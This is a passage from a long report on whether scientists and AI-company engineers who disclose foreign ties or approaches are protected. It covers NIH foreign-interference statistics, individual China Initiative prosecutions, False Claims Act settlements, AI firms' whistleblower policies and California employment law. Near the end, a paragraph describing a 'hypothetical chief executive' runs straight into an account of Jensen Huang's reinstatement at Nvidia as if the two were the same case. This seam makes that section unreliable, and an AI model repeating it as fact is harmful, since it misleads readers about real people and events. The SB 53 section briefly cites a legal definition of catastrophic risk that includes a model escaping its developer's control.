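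Employers can adopt the marker more easily than the race to report first. An employee's lawyer could tell the company that a client has had a foreign contact that may have broken its rules, and obtain a marker that preserves the date of that report for 30 days without naming anyone. The employee would then have time to take advice without losing credit for reporting promptly. The company would not know during that time which systems were at risk, so it might allow only a few days when the lawyer says that secrets have already leaked.

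A weak form of the race does exist when one cover company approaches many people at the same employer. Once somebody reports the company, the security team can look for others who dealt with it, so each of them is more likely to be discovered. The employer could name the company and offer its usual terms to everyone who comes forward within two weeks. Unlike the Division, it should not limit the offer to the first person, because one defector is enough to collapse a cartel, whereas every recruited employee who stays silent can keep passing information. It should not make this announcement if the recruiter has threatened anyone's family.

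## Scientists who disclosed foreign affiliations in US investigations

In 2018, US agencies began asking about university scientists' unreported ties to China. Unlike a company in a cartel, the scientists had no leniency terms to read before deciding whether to disclose. Few have been shown to have passed on secrets. Most had not listed a second job, a grant or a title at a Chinese institution on a form. At least two lost their jobs even though, by their own account or the government's, they had told their university about work in China for years.

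The federal government funds much of American university research. Grant applicants have to list their other support, partly so that agencies do not pay twice for the same work or fund someone with no time to do it. China's *talent programmes*, the best known of which is the Thousand Talents Program, offer scientists abroad money, laboratories and titles for working part of the year in China. Joining one was generally legal, but hiding it from a US agency could be a crime.

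In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage and theft of technology. Prosecutors soon began charging professors with fraud for leaving Chinese posts off grant applications. WilmerHale's *DOJ Revives China Initiative Tactics*, a law firm's note to universities, says that most of the prominent cases against professors had no clear connection to national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, also began writing to universities in 2018, and many more scientists lost their jobs because of its letters than because of the prosecutions.

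### How a letter became a dismissal

NIH awards its grants to institutions, and it has no power to dismiss a professor. NIH's *Process for Handling Allegations Related to Foreign Interference* sets out what it does instead:

1. NIH hears of a possible problem from the institution, its own staff, an anonymous tip or law enforcement.
2. Staff check whether the scientist works on an NIH grant and what the scientist has declared.
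3. A senior official writes to the institution, usually to the vice-president for research. The letter asks for the scientist's foreign contracts and grant papers, with translations, and for a reply within 30 to 60 days.
4. Staff look in the reply for overlapping research, money or working time.
5. NIH can then ask for a different lead scientist, hold back new awards, restrict funds, recover money or refer the case to the inspector general.

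Because the letter goes to the employer, the scientist may first hear of it when a university official starts asking questions. The university then runs its own investigation and decides what to do about the scientist's job. Patricia Valdez, NIH's research integrity officer, stressed this division of labour to a congressional subcommittee (Valdez (2025), in *NIH Testimony on Research Security and Foreign Interference*).

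She is formally right, but a large medical school may depend on NIH for hundreds of other grants. If it keeps the scientist, it has to defend every contract and explain every omission to its biggest funder. Dismissal is quicker and shows NIH that the school takes the matter seriously, so NIH could make dismissal likely without asking for it.

### What happened to 273 scientists

NIH received allegations about 721 scientists between 2017 and June 12, 2026, and contacted institutions about 273 of them. Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, give the results:

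| | Scientists | Share of the 273 |
|---|---|---|
| Case concerned China | 243 | 89% |
| At least one serious violation | 236 | 86% |
| Dismissed or resigned | 122 | 45% |
| Kept the job but lost NIH grants | 57 | 21% |
| Removed from reviewing grant applications | 214 | 78% |
| No violation found | 10 | 4% |
| Convicted of a crime | 3 | 1% |

A "serious violation" here means an undisclosed grant, talent award, patent, shareholding or other financial conflict. It need not involve anything secret. In these cases, about forty scientists lost a job for every one convicted.

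The same summary divides the cases by how NIH learned of them:

| Source | Cases | Dismissed or resigned | Lost grants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 135 | 47 (35%) | 37 (27%) |
| "Self-disclosure" | 85 | 46 (54%) | 13 (15%) |
| FBI | 53 | 29 (55%) | 7 (13%) |

Under NIH's procedure, "self-disclosure" in this table means disclosure by the institution. People in the self-disclosed cases lost their jobs about as often as people the FBI reported, and much more often than people NIH found itself, so a scientist who saw only the table would probably say nothing. But some of those dismissals could have come before the disclosure and so could not have resulted from it. If a university searched a professor's email, dismissed him and only then told NIH, his case would appear in the same row as that of a colleague who had gone to the dean voluntarily.

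Other features of the data weaken the comparison further. One hospital, Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, accounts for a fifth of the self-disclosed cases, or about 17. If all 17 scientists lost their jobs, the share of the other self-disclosed scientists who lost theirs would be about 43 per cent, which is not clearly different from 35 per cent in groups of this size. Most of the self-disclosed cases also date from 2020 or later, while most of the others date from 2018 and 2019. And the categories seem to have changed. Lauer (2021), in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes*, attributed 75 cases to law enforcement, but the 2026 summary attributes only 53 to the FBI even though the total has grown.

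Like the published clearance decisions, the figures leave out cases that were resolved quietly, because NIH closes most allegations without contacting an institution. But they show that when a university reported one of its own scientists and NIH followed up, the scientist usually faced serious consequences.

Valdez told Congress that institutions' own reports had risen from just over 10 per cent of cases to more than half, and credited better awareness of the rules. The summary by Valdez and colleagues supports the percentages but suggests that the share grew because NIH's own staff and the FBI were finding far fewer cases. Universities did not report more often, at least in cases that NIH pursued. NIH contacted institutions regarding 20 self-disclosed cases in the first year and a half and 65 in the next six and a half years, or roughly 13 a year and then 10.

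### When the university already knew

Xiao-Jiang Li studied Huntington's disease at Emory University in Atlanta, where he ran a laboratory with his wife, Shihua Li. Both were US citizens and had worked there for 23 years. On May 16, 2019, while he was travelling in China, Emory dismissed them both and closed the laboratory.

ScienceInsider's *Terminated Emory researcher disputes university’s allegations about China ties* (2019) reports Emory's claim that the couple had not fully disclosed their foreign funding or the extent of their work in China. Emory said a letter from NIH had prompted its investigation. Li replied that he had told Emory about his Chinese research every year since 2012 and had been handing over documents since November 2018. He said officials had then searched his email and relied on unsigned contracts and draft proposals, without giving him a chance to respond. He also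 said that four Chinese postdoctoral researchers in the laboratory had 30 days to leave the country. Times Higher Education's *Fired Chinese academics victims of US university ‘kangaroo court’* (2019) reports that the couple's lawyer called the process a "kangaroo court".

A year later Li pleaded guilty to filing a false tax return. The Department of Justice's *Former Emory University professor and Chinese “Thousand Talents” participant convicted and sentenced* says he joined Thousand Talents in late 2011 and earned at least $500,000 at two Chinese institutions over six years without reporting it to the tax authorities. The judge gave him a year's probation and ordered him to repay $35,089.

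The two accounts of what Li disclosed can both be true. He could have told Emory about his research in China every year without mentioning the salary. His published papers named his Chinese affiliations, so he hardly kept the work secret, but because he hid half a million dollars from the tax office, he had a reason to be vague about the money with Emory too. His conviction does not settle whether Emory treated him fairly. Emory dismissed him a year before the plea and, by his account, never showed him the report it had sent to NIH.

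C.K. Shum's case at Ohio State University is a clearer example of a scientist telling his employer. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with the university, signed in August 2026, says that Shum had listed his positions at Chinese universities and state research bodies in his annual activity reports since at least 2014. Ohio State did not tell NASA or the National Science Foundation (NSF), which were funding his research. In September 2019 the university also learned that he belonged to a Thousand Talents programme, which he admitted. In 2023 it 
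told the two agencies and began formal disciplinary proceedings against him at the same time.

Ohio State denies these allegations by the government. A spokesperson told Higher Ed Dive that the university had reported the affiliations voluntarily and cooperated throughout. Ohio State dismissed Shum in January 2026.

Shum's annual reports did not cover everything, since Ohio State apparently learned of the talent programme only later, but they gave the university years to ask him for more information. The staff who read faculty activity reports may never have spoken to the staff who submitted grant applications. This failing is common in large organisations, and employees outside those offices cannot see it. A scientist in Shum's position could have believed that the university knew and did not mind.

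In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with hiding several Chinese appointments when he applied for an Energy Department grant. MIT paid for his defence, and its president said publicly that much of the Chinese money in the case was part of a research agreement with MIT itself. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after Energy Department officials said that he had not been obliged to list the appointments.

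MIT had signed the agreement itself, so it could hardly claim that Chen had concealed it, and defending him also meant defending the university. Emory could treat Li's work in China as something he had done on his own. A scientist is probably safer if the university has approved a foreign tie in writing than if it has only received a form.

### Explaining after the questions start

Xifeng Wu directed a centre for public health and genomics at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. According to a 2019 *Bloomberg Businessweek* article, the hospital's investigators concluded that she had not declared all her roles at Chinese institutions. They also said that she had let staff and junior colleagues handle confidential grant applications that NIH had sent her to review. Much of that help was clerical, such as printing and typing, and MD Anderson had itself encouraged its scientists to work with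 Chinese hospitals. Prosecutors never charged Wu, who resigned in January 2019 after a three-month inquiry and took a university post in China.

NIH has published nothing that shows how often a full and early answer saved someone in her position. Lauer based the scenarios in his summary on real cases, with identifying details removed, and they concern people who lied. In one, a scientist said his talent award was "just an honor, nothing more". His medical school then found his signed contract, which included a salary of more than $100,000 a year, and he still denied working abroad. Another claimed he had only lent his name to a former student's grant, though he had played a major part in writing it. Both schools took what Lauer calls an "employment action".

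These scenarios make the dismissals look reasonable, as they were presumably meant to. They also suggest that lying about the contract often hurt the scientists as much as the contract itself, as it did for the intelligence branch chief who lost her clearance. But they don't show what happens to a scientist who hands over the contract on the first day.

Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, did not come forward. A visiting scholar who had quarrelled with him made accusations against him to the authorities. The university said in August 2019 that it had learned of possible crimes that spring and reported them. Prosecutors alleged he had hidden a full-time job at Fuzhou University. His lawyers denied he had taken up the job and said he had done all the research his US grants paid for.

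A jury convicted Tao on four counts in April 2022. The trial judge threw out three of them. An appeals court threw out the fourth in July 2024 because prosecutors had not shown that the missing information mattered to any decision about a grant. By then the university had dismissed him. Tao filed a discrimination complaint in June 2023 and is suing the university, alleging bias over his race and national origin.

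| Scientist | What the employer knew beforehand | Job | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Emory | Research in China, by his account | Dismissed 2019 | Guilty plea over taxes |
| Shum, Ohio State | Chinese posts, by the government's account | Dismissed 2026 | None announced |
| Chen, MIT | The main Chinese agreement, which it had signed | Kept | Dropped |
| Wu, MD Anderson | Some of her work with China | Resigned 2019 | None |
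| Tao, Kansas | Not the alleged job | Dismissed | Convictions overturned |

The table covers only five people, chosen because their cases became public, so it cannot establish a rule. Still, it gives little support to the idea that telling the university was enough, and it shows that scientists gained little at work from winning in court. Winning could also take years. A judge dismissed the last charges against a former Georgia Tech professor in April 2025, more than four years after his indictment, according to Riggall (2025), in *Judge Ends 'China Initiative' Prosecution Of Ex-Ga. Tech Prof*.

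Like Li's case, Mingqing Xiao's moved from his grant forms to his finances. Xiao, a professor at Southern Illinois University, was cleared of grant fraud in 2022 but convicted of failing to report a foreign bank account, according to Steptoe, the firm that defended him. Anyone about to disclose a paid post abroad therefore has good reason to ask a tax lawyer about the income first.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

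Many scientists who never received a letter were frightened too. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and colleagues analysed a survey of about 1,300 faculty members of Chinese descent at US universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. In the survey, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more.

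The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. Another survey, run in 2021 by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, included scientists not of Chinese descent for comparison. About half of the respondents of Chinese descent reported considerable fear of US government surveillance, compared with about 12 per cent of the others. General unease about politics cannot explain a gap that wide.

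Neither survey measured whether frightened scientists disclosed less. Some may have filled in their forms more carefully than before. But a scientist who stops applying for federal grants no longer has to tell the agencies anything, so the government may have stopped receiving disclosures from some of the people it most wanted to know about.

An advisory panel to the Department of Homeland Security similarly found in June 2024 that the China Initiative and the suspicion around it had discouraged research. JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* quotes a critic who called NIH's enforcement "counter-productive and unnecessarily punitive" and said it had driven away scores of talented scientists.

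### The amnesty that never opened

On January 22, 2021, two days after the Justice Department announced Chen's indictment, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the department was considering an amnesty. It would have let academics declare past foreign funding without being punished for what they disclosed. Senior officials had discussed the idea for months and circulated a draft, so it dated from the Trump administration, which had also started the China Initiative. According to Churchill's *Senators warn US Justice Department not to give amnesty to academics*, the department hoped to learn how much foreign funding there was.

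The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology supported the plan within days. Corb (2021) argued in *ASBMB supports amnesty for academics to disclose foreign funding* that the plan would let scientists correct honest mistakes and help investigators focus on real wrongdoing. He named four scientists whose careers suffered after they were accused of secretly working with China, although prosecutors later dropped the charges.

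Eight Republican senators, among them Marco Rubio, Tom Cotton and Susan Collins, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland on May 5 to object to the programme, which they expected the Justice Department to start within weeks. In the letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2021), they complained that the department had not consulted Congress, which had just passed laws against foreign influence on campuses, and had not properly consulted the inspectors general who investigate grant fraud. They worried about the programme's effect on more than a dozen criminal cases already under way, and about the signal it would send to researchers who were thinking of stealing research or hiding ties to a foreign military.

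The objection about pending cases is a good one, because a professor on trial for hiding a grant could fairly ask why a colleague who had hidden a larger one was going free. The department could have answered it by excluding anyone already under investigation, as the cartel programme's guarantee does, and by setting a closing date for the funding the amnesty covered. The senators' fear of rewarding people who "broke federal law to steal" research is weaker. The plan as the press described it covered undisclosed money, so a scientist who disclosed a grant would have had no protection for stealing a colleague's data.

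The department did not respond when Inside Higher Ed asked about the letter. It never opened the programme and gave no public reason. In February 2022 it ended the China Initiative. According to WilmerHale, it cited the drain on its resources, the chilling effect on research and damage to public confidence. Scientists then had less reason to fear prosecution, but still had no promise about what would happen if they corrected an old form.

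The amnesty would have helped less than either side seemed to think. The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute, but of the 273 scientists in NIH's cases, only three were convicted, while 122 lost their jobs. Universities could still have dismissed anyone who came forward, and NIH could still have recovered its money. Li might have avoided a charge for leaving his Chinese work off a grant application but still faced a tax charge. To cover the risks scientists actually faced, the amnesty would have needed universities and funding agencies to join it.

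### Correcting the record under the newer rules

Federal agencies have since made the rules clearer. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, required them to standardise what researchers must disclose. White House guidance issued a year later lists whether and when a researcher self-disclosed among the factors an agency should weigh in deciding on a penalty. Like the mitigating condition for prompt correction in the clearance rules, self-disclosure does not guarantee leniency.

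Valdez testified that policies under the memorandum caution against applying new requirements to old conduct. Under NIH's assessment rules, only active participation in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" now disqualifies a scientist automatically, though other foreign ties may raise the risk rating or lead to questions. These policies would have helped someone who left an unpaid title off a form in 2014, when many universities were vague about whether such titles had to be reported.

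Researchers also carry more personal risk than before. Since 2021 NIH has required senior scientists to certify their own statements of outside support, so a mistake is harder to blame on the grants office. If a university discovers that a scientist on a current grant left something out, it must immediately send NIH a corrected statement, so the scientist cannot correct the record in confidence. If the omission may be a crime affecting the grant, NIH's *4.1.36 Mandatory Disclosures* also requires the university to report it to the inspector general.

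### Why a university may act against someone who tells it

After 2022 the Justice Department turned from charging scientists to suing the universities that employed them. It used the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly obtains federal money on false information can owe three times the government's loss. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. The government needs only to show that its case is more likely true than not, a much easier standard than in a criminal trial. WilmerHale lists five settlements:

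| University | Settled | Amount | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State | November 2022 | $875,000 | 1 |
| Stanford | October 2023 | $1.9 million | 12 |
| Maryland | July 2024 | $500,000 | 3 |
| Albany | September 2024 | $313,000 | 1 |
| Delaware | December 2024 | $715,000 | 1 |

By November 2025 the department had opened several more investigations in quick succession. WilmerHale, which sells advice on such cases, says investigators were searching for journal articles that acknowledged a US agency and had co-authors in China. Scientists with NASA grants are especially at risk because a 2011 law bars the agency from spending money on joint work with Chinese institutions without special permission.

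A university that honestly knows nothing about a professor's Chinese post has a defence, but it loses that defence once the professor tells someone there. Under the False Claims Act, a court may then award double damages instead of triple if the university cooperates fully and gives the government everything it knows within 30 days of finding out and before any case begins. On a $1 million grant, that could save it $1 million. Ohio State took more than three years to tell the agencies about Shum's talent programme, and did so only after paying to settle claims over a different professor.

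The department's published guidelines give organisations another reason to punish the researcher, because they offer more lenient settlements to those that identify the people responsible and discipline or replace them. The professor who made the disclosure will usually be the first person identified, even if an administrator filed the professor's reports for years without reading them.

A university's settlement does not protect the individual scientist either. Ohio State agreed to pay $2.1 million over Shum and his laboratory, but the Department of Justice kept the right to pursue him personally, and the university must help it do so. The department also kept its False Claims Act claims against the university. When the University of Texas at San Antonio settled over a NASA agreement, a US attorney named the professor involved and criticised his "close relationship with Chinese researchers",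 according to the Department of Justice announcement.

Agencies have added to the pressure in 2026. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley in April over claims that researchers there had not disclosed enough about foreign funding. In October, the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). When one omission can put a whole campus's grants at risk, colleagues may also want the researcher removed.

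Suppose a physicist tells her dean on March 1 that she left an unpaid Chinese title off a NASA application. The university's lawyers, who do not represent her, will want a full account before the end of the month, and the university cannot promise to keep her disclosure confidential. But the False Claims Act does not require the university to dismiss her, and the guidelines call only for appropriate discipline, which for an unpaid title could be a written warning. If the university had already published a scale of penalties that included such warnings, it could keep her on and still tell the government everything.

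## Whether an AI company can bind itself not to punish reporters

A university that publishes a scale of penalties can still ignore it when a funder complains. AI companies depend less on federal grants, but an engineer who reports a foreign approach also faces the risk that her employer will change its mind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have made any public promise to staff who report such approaches. They may have unpublished rules, and companies that train people to recognise honeypots presumably also tell them whom to call.

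### What the companies have published

The *Raising Concerns Policy*, which OpenAI (2026) revised in January, is the most detailed public policy on speaking up. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and counts dismissal, demotion and "reducing your responsibilities" as retaliation. Staff can report to a manager, the compliance team, the lawyers or the security investigators, or use an anonymous line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days.

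In its policy, OpenAI asks for reports of misconduct by its own people, suppliers or partners, and of risks from its AI. A stranger writing from a fake consultancy is neither a colleague nor a supplier, so the wording may not cover an engineer who reports him. She could reasonably argue that OpenAI also welcomes reports of misconduct it has not listed, and that it protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but she would probably be arguing this after something had already gone wrong.

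OpenAI's policy helps an engineer less if she has already done some of what a recruiter asked. The company's examples of misconduct include undisclosed activities or relationships and giving confidential information to outsiders, so an engineer who reports two paid calls with a recruiter is reporting her own misconduct. Like the Danish hospital rule, OpenAI's promise protects her from punishment for reporting the calls but not for taking them.

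Anthropic describes three reporting channels on a page it updated in July 2026, none of which is well suited to reporting a recruiter's message. One is an alert system for harmful uses of its services, and another is a forum for safety suggestions. The third takes anonymous reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its policy on those reports in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI staff who raise concerns, called this a partial whistleblowing policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

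Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Google, Meta and Microsoft do have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation against people who report misconduct. Like OpenAI's policy, those codes mainly protect people who report someone else.

### What at-will employment leaves a reporter

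OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where either the employer or the employee can normally end a job that has no fixed term. Courts and lawmakers have made exceptions, and an engineer whose company fired her after she made a report could try to invoke several of them.

She could argue that the company had created an implied contract to dismiss her only for good reason. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), the California Supreme Court let a manager make that argument based on his nearly seven years' service, his promotions, spoken assurances and written guidelines on dismissal. A handbook passage about protecting reporters could also support her argument. But technology companies usually have new staff sign a statement that the job is at will. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the court noted that judges had mostly refused to let an implied understanding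 override such a signed term. AIWI also warns AI staff that at-will disclaimers "typically preserve full management discretion".

A company can also withdraw a policy. Pacific Bell told its managers in 1986 that it would offer them other jobs if theirs were eliminated, and ended that policy in 1992. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer may end such a policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits. An employee who reported an approach while a policy was in force could argue that her protection had vested, but *Asmus* does not settle whether it would.

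*Promissory estoppel* lets a court enforce a clear promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. It suits reporters well because they cannot take back a disclosure. Christopher Cooke won his case on similar reasoning, although his opponent was a government bound by due process. The signed at-will statement is again an obstacle, since the company will argue that nobody could reasonably rely on a handbook that disclaimed any promise.

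California also forbids dismissals that violate an important public policy. The leading case is *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which a man said that an oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. An engineer fired for telling the FBI about attempted espionage would have a decent claim under this rule, but one who told only her company might not. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), an employee said that he was fired for warning his company that his new supervisor was under FBI investigation for embezzlement. The court rejected that part of his case because the warning served only the company's private interest. Espionage arguably threatens the public too, but the engineer would have to go to court to establish that.

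Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects employees who report something they reasonably believe breaks the law to the government, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Courts have applied it to wrongdoing by people other than the employer. Since 2024, the law has included a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the decision, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision anyway.

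This is probably the best protection for an employee in California who reports an approach, but it is weakest for the earliest reports, because offering someone $300 for an essay is not a crime, while trying to obtain trade secrets for a foreign government is. An engineer who reports the essay offer straight away, as her employer would want, may have less legal cover than one who waits until she is asked for source code.

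### Whether AI whistleblower laws cover foreign pressure

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, adds protection for staff at companies that train the largest AI models. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, a company may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The same applies to reports that the company has broken the Act's transparency rules.

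According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model must also do one of a few things in that incident, such as help create a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. If a man phones an engineer and threatens her brother, the threat does not by itself meet this definition. She could argue that stolen *model weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, might one day help someone build such a weapon, but she would have to connect the phone call to a mass-casualty event. Even a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury.

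The transparency rules might protect her better. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers several topics, including how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. If the caller's questions reveal that the company is not following its own framework, she can report that as a breach. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, interprets the law as protecting all employees who report a breach. If a catastrophic risk involves no breach, the law protects only "covered employees" who report it, meaning those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear which jobs count.

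The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover foreign pressure more directly. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), the bill would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity steal the technology. An engineer threatened by a foreign state could plausibly describe her own situation as such a lapse.

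In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment was still pending in late August and does not appear to have become law since. House committees approved eleven other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A draft House bill would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*) and, depending on its final wording, could weaken SB 53.

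| What the engineer reports | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger offers money for an essay | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| A caller threatens her brother and asks for model weights | Covered if she reasonably believes it is a crime | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| The company is breaking its own published rules on protecting weights | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
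| She has already answered one of the caller's questions | Her report may be covered, but not her answer | Same | Same |

These laws deal with an employer that wants to silence someone. A company usually wants to know about a foreign approach but may still decide that the person who reported it is a risk.

### Losing access without losing the job

A company can damage a reporter's career even while keeping her on full pay. AI researchers need access to the current model, the code that trains it and a share of the company's computing power. If a researcher loses that access for six months, her project may move on without her, and her next promotion will depend on work she could not do.

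Colleagues will probably notice too. OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other staff cannot enter, according to the *Financial Times* report that Constantin summarises. An engineer whose badge stops working at one of those doors will have to give her teammates some explanation.

She would struggle to treat the loss of access as a dismissal. California law counts a resignation as a dismissal only if the employer made conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have had to leave, and dull work on full pay rarely qualifies. Under OpenAI's policy, she could complain that the company had reduced her responsibilities. But a justified protective access change also reduces someone's responsibilities, so a company that wants to use one honestly needs a way to distinguish it from a penalty:

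| | Protective access change | Penalty in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Written down and tied to what the foreign state asked for | A general loss of trust |
| Duration | A fixed date for a new decision | "Until further notice" |
| Pay | Salary, bonus and share vesting continue | Pay falls as the work shrinks |
| Review | Someone outside the security team can overturn it | Only the person who imposed it can lift it |

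Suppose an engineer reports that a caller has threatened her brother and wants a list of the data used to train an unreleased model. The company could block her access to that data for 30 days, leave the rest of her access alone and tell her why. If the caller later asks for something else, the company can widen the restriction. If it shut her out of every research system on the first day, other employees would learn to keep quiet about their own callers.

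How long to restrict her access is the hardest part to get right, because the danger may last as long as her brother lives in that country. A company cannot honestly promise to restore access by a certain date, but it can promise to reconsider the restriction by then and to find her work of equal standing if it has to stay. It could also base her performance rating for those months on her previous ratings, so that a manager cannot mark her down for work she was not allowed to do.

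### When nationality affects the response

Reports of threats to relatives abroad will come mostly from employees of a few national origins. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act forbid employers from treating people worse because of where they or their families come from.

A company that changes an employee's job but keeps her pay the same still faces legal risk. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant said that her department had moved her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost her place on an FBI task force and her regular schedule. The Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a transfer under Title VII must show "some harm" to the terms of her job, but that the harm need not be serious. An engineer who loses access to important systems because of her national origin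 could probably meet that test.

Title VII's national security exception covers only jobs for which a federal law or presidential order imposes a security requirement. A company cannot create such a requirement itself. Export rules sometimes bar companies from sharing controlled technology with certain foreign citizens without a licence. That can justify withholding the technology, but not treating someone differently because she reported a phone call.

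Suppose two engineers each report that a recruiter offered $5,000 for details of a product. One grew up in Toronto and the other in Shanghai, and neither has received a threat. If the company thanks the first and restricts the second, it will face a discrimination claim. If the second engineer adds that police have visited her mother, the company can respond to the visit, as long as it would respond the same way if police had visited the first engineer's mother.

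A rule restricting everyone with close family in certain countries is harder to defend. It doesn't mention origin, but it would mainly affect a few groups, and under California law the company would have to show that the rule was necessary for the business. A rule that applies only after a specific request or threat is legally safer and less likely to discourage reports.

### What companies have done with their discretion

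In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements. They quoted a description of the clauses as barring people from criticising the company "for the rest of their lives". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements.

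That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for taking concerns to federal regulators (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company with changing its policy but said that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" (The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*).

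To keep employees quiet, OpenAI had used pay they thought was theirs, and it backed down because the agreements became public. Someone who reports a foreign approach can seldom count on publicity. If she has relatives abroad, a newspaper article about her could endanger them, so she needs protection that works in private.

According to a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne republished as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), some OpenAI staff had told senior leaders and the board that the company's security controls were weak, even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about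 keeping up with competitors than about security.

The article relies on five unnamed people and does not describe OpenAI punishing anyone for these warnings. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories. According to one source, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Still, an engineer who has seen colleagues' warnings lead to no action has less reason to make a report that could leave her worse off, even if she believes nobody would punish her.

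Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Other employees deciding whether to speak up had no good way to check either account.

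Consider a hypothetical chief executive who admits to an affair with an executive at another technology company. US officials believe that a foreign intelligence service had recruited the woman and that she was passing it information. The foreign government denies any espionage, and the chief executive disputes that she was an agent. He resigns within about a week, and the chair then says that the board does not intend to bring him back. A board with this discretion could treat another employee who disclosed a similar relationship very differently.

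On November 22 President Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and the next day the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). In an account Nvidia published that day, the board said that several discussions with Huang had satisfied the directors about his "candor and ability to lead", and that senior US officials had given them confidence that his return posed no national security risk. Huang said he was returning with "the greatest humility" and would cooperate with the independent directors' investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. At a Senate hearing on December 3 he apologised for falling short of company standards.

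A governance expert quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) thought the directors had shown a "lack of courage". The board could reply that a publicly known relationship is much less useful for blackmail than a hidden one, and that officials had seen intelligence the directors had not. But it reinstated Huang before its own investigation finished, and its announcement mentions no report from him before the affair became public. An ordinary engineer with a similar secret could hardly expect the president to request her reinstatement, and Nvidia does not appear to have published any rule that would give her the same treatment.

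### Ways to make a promise believable

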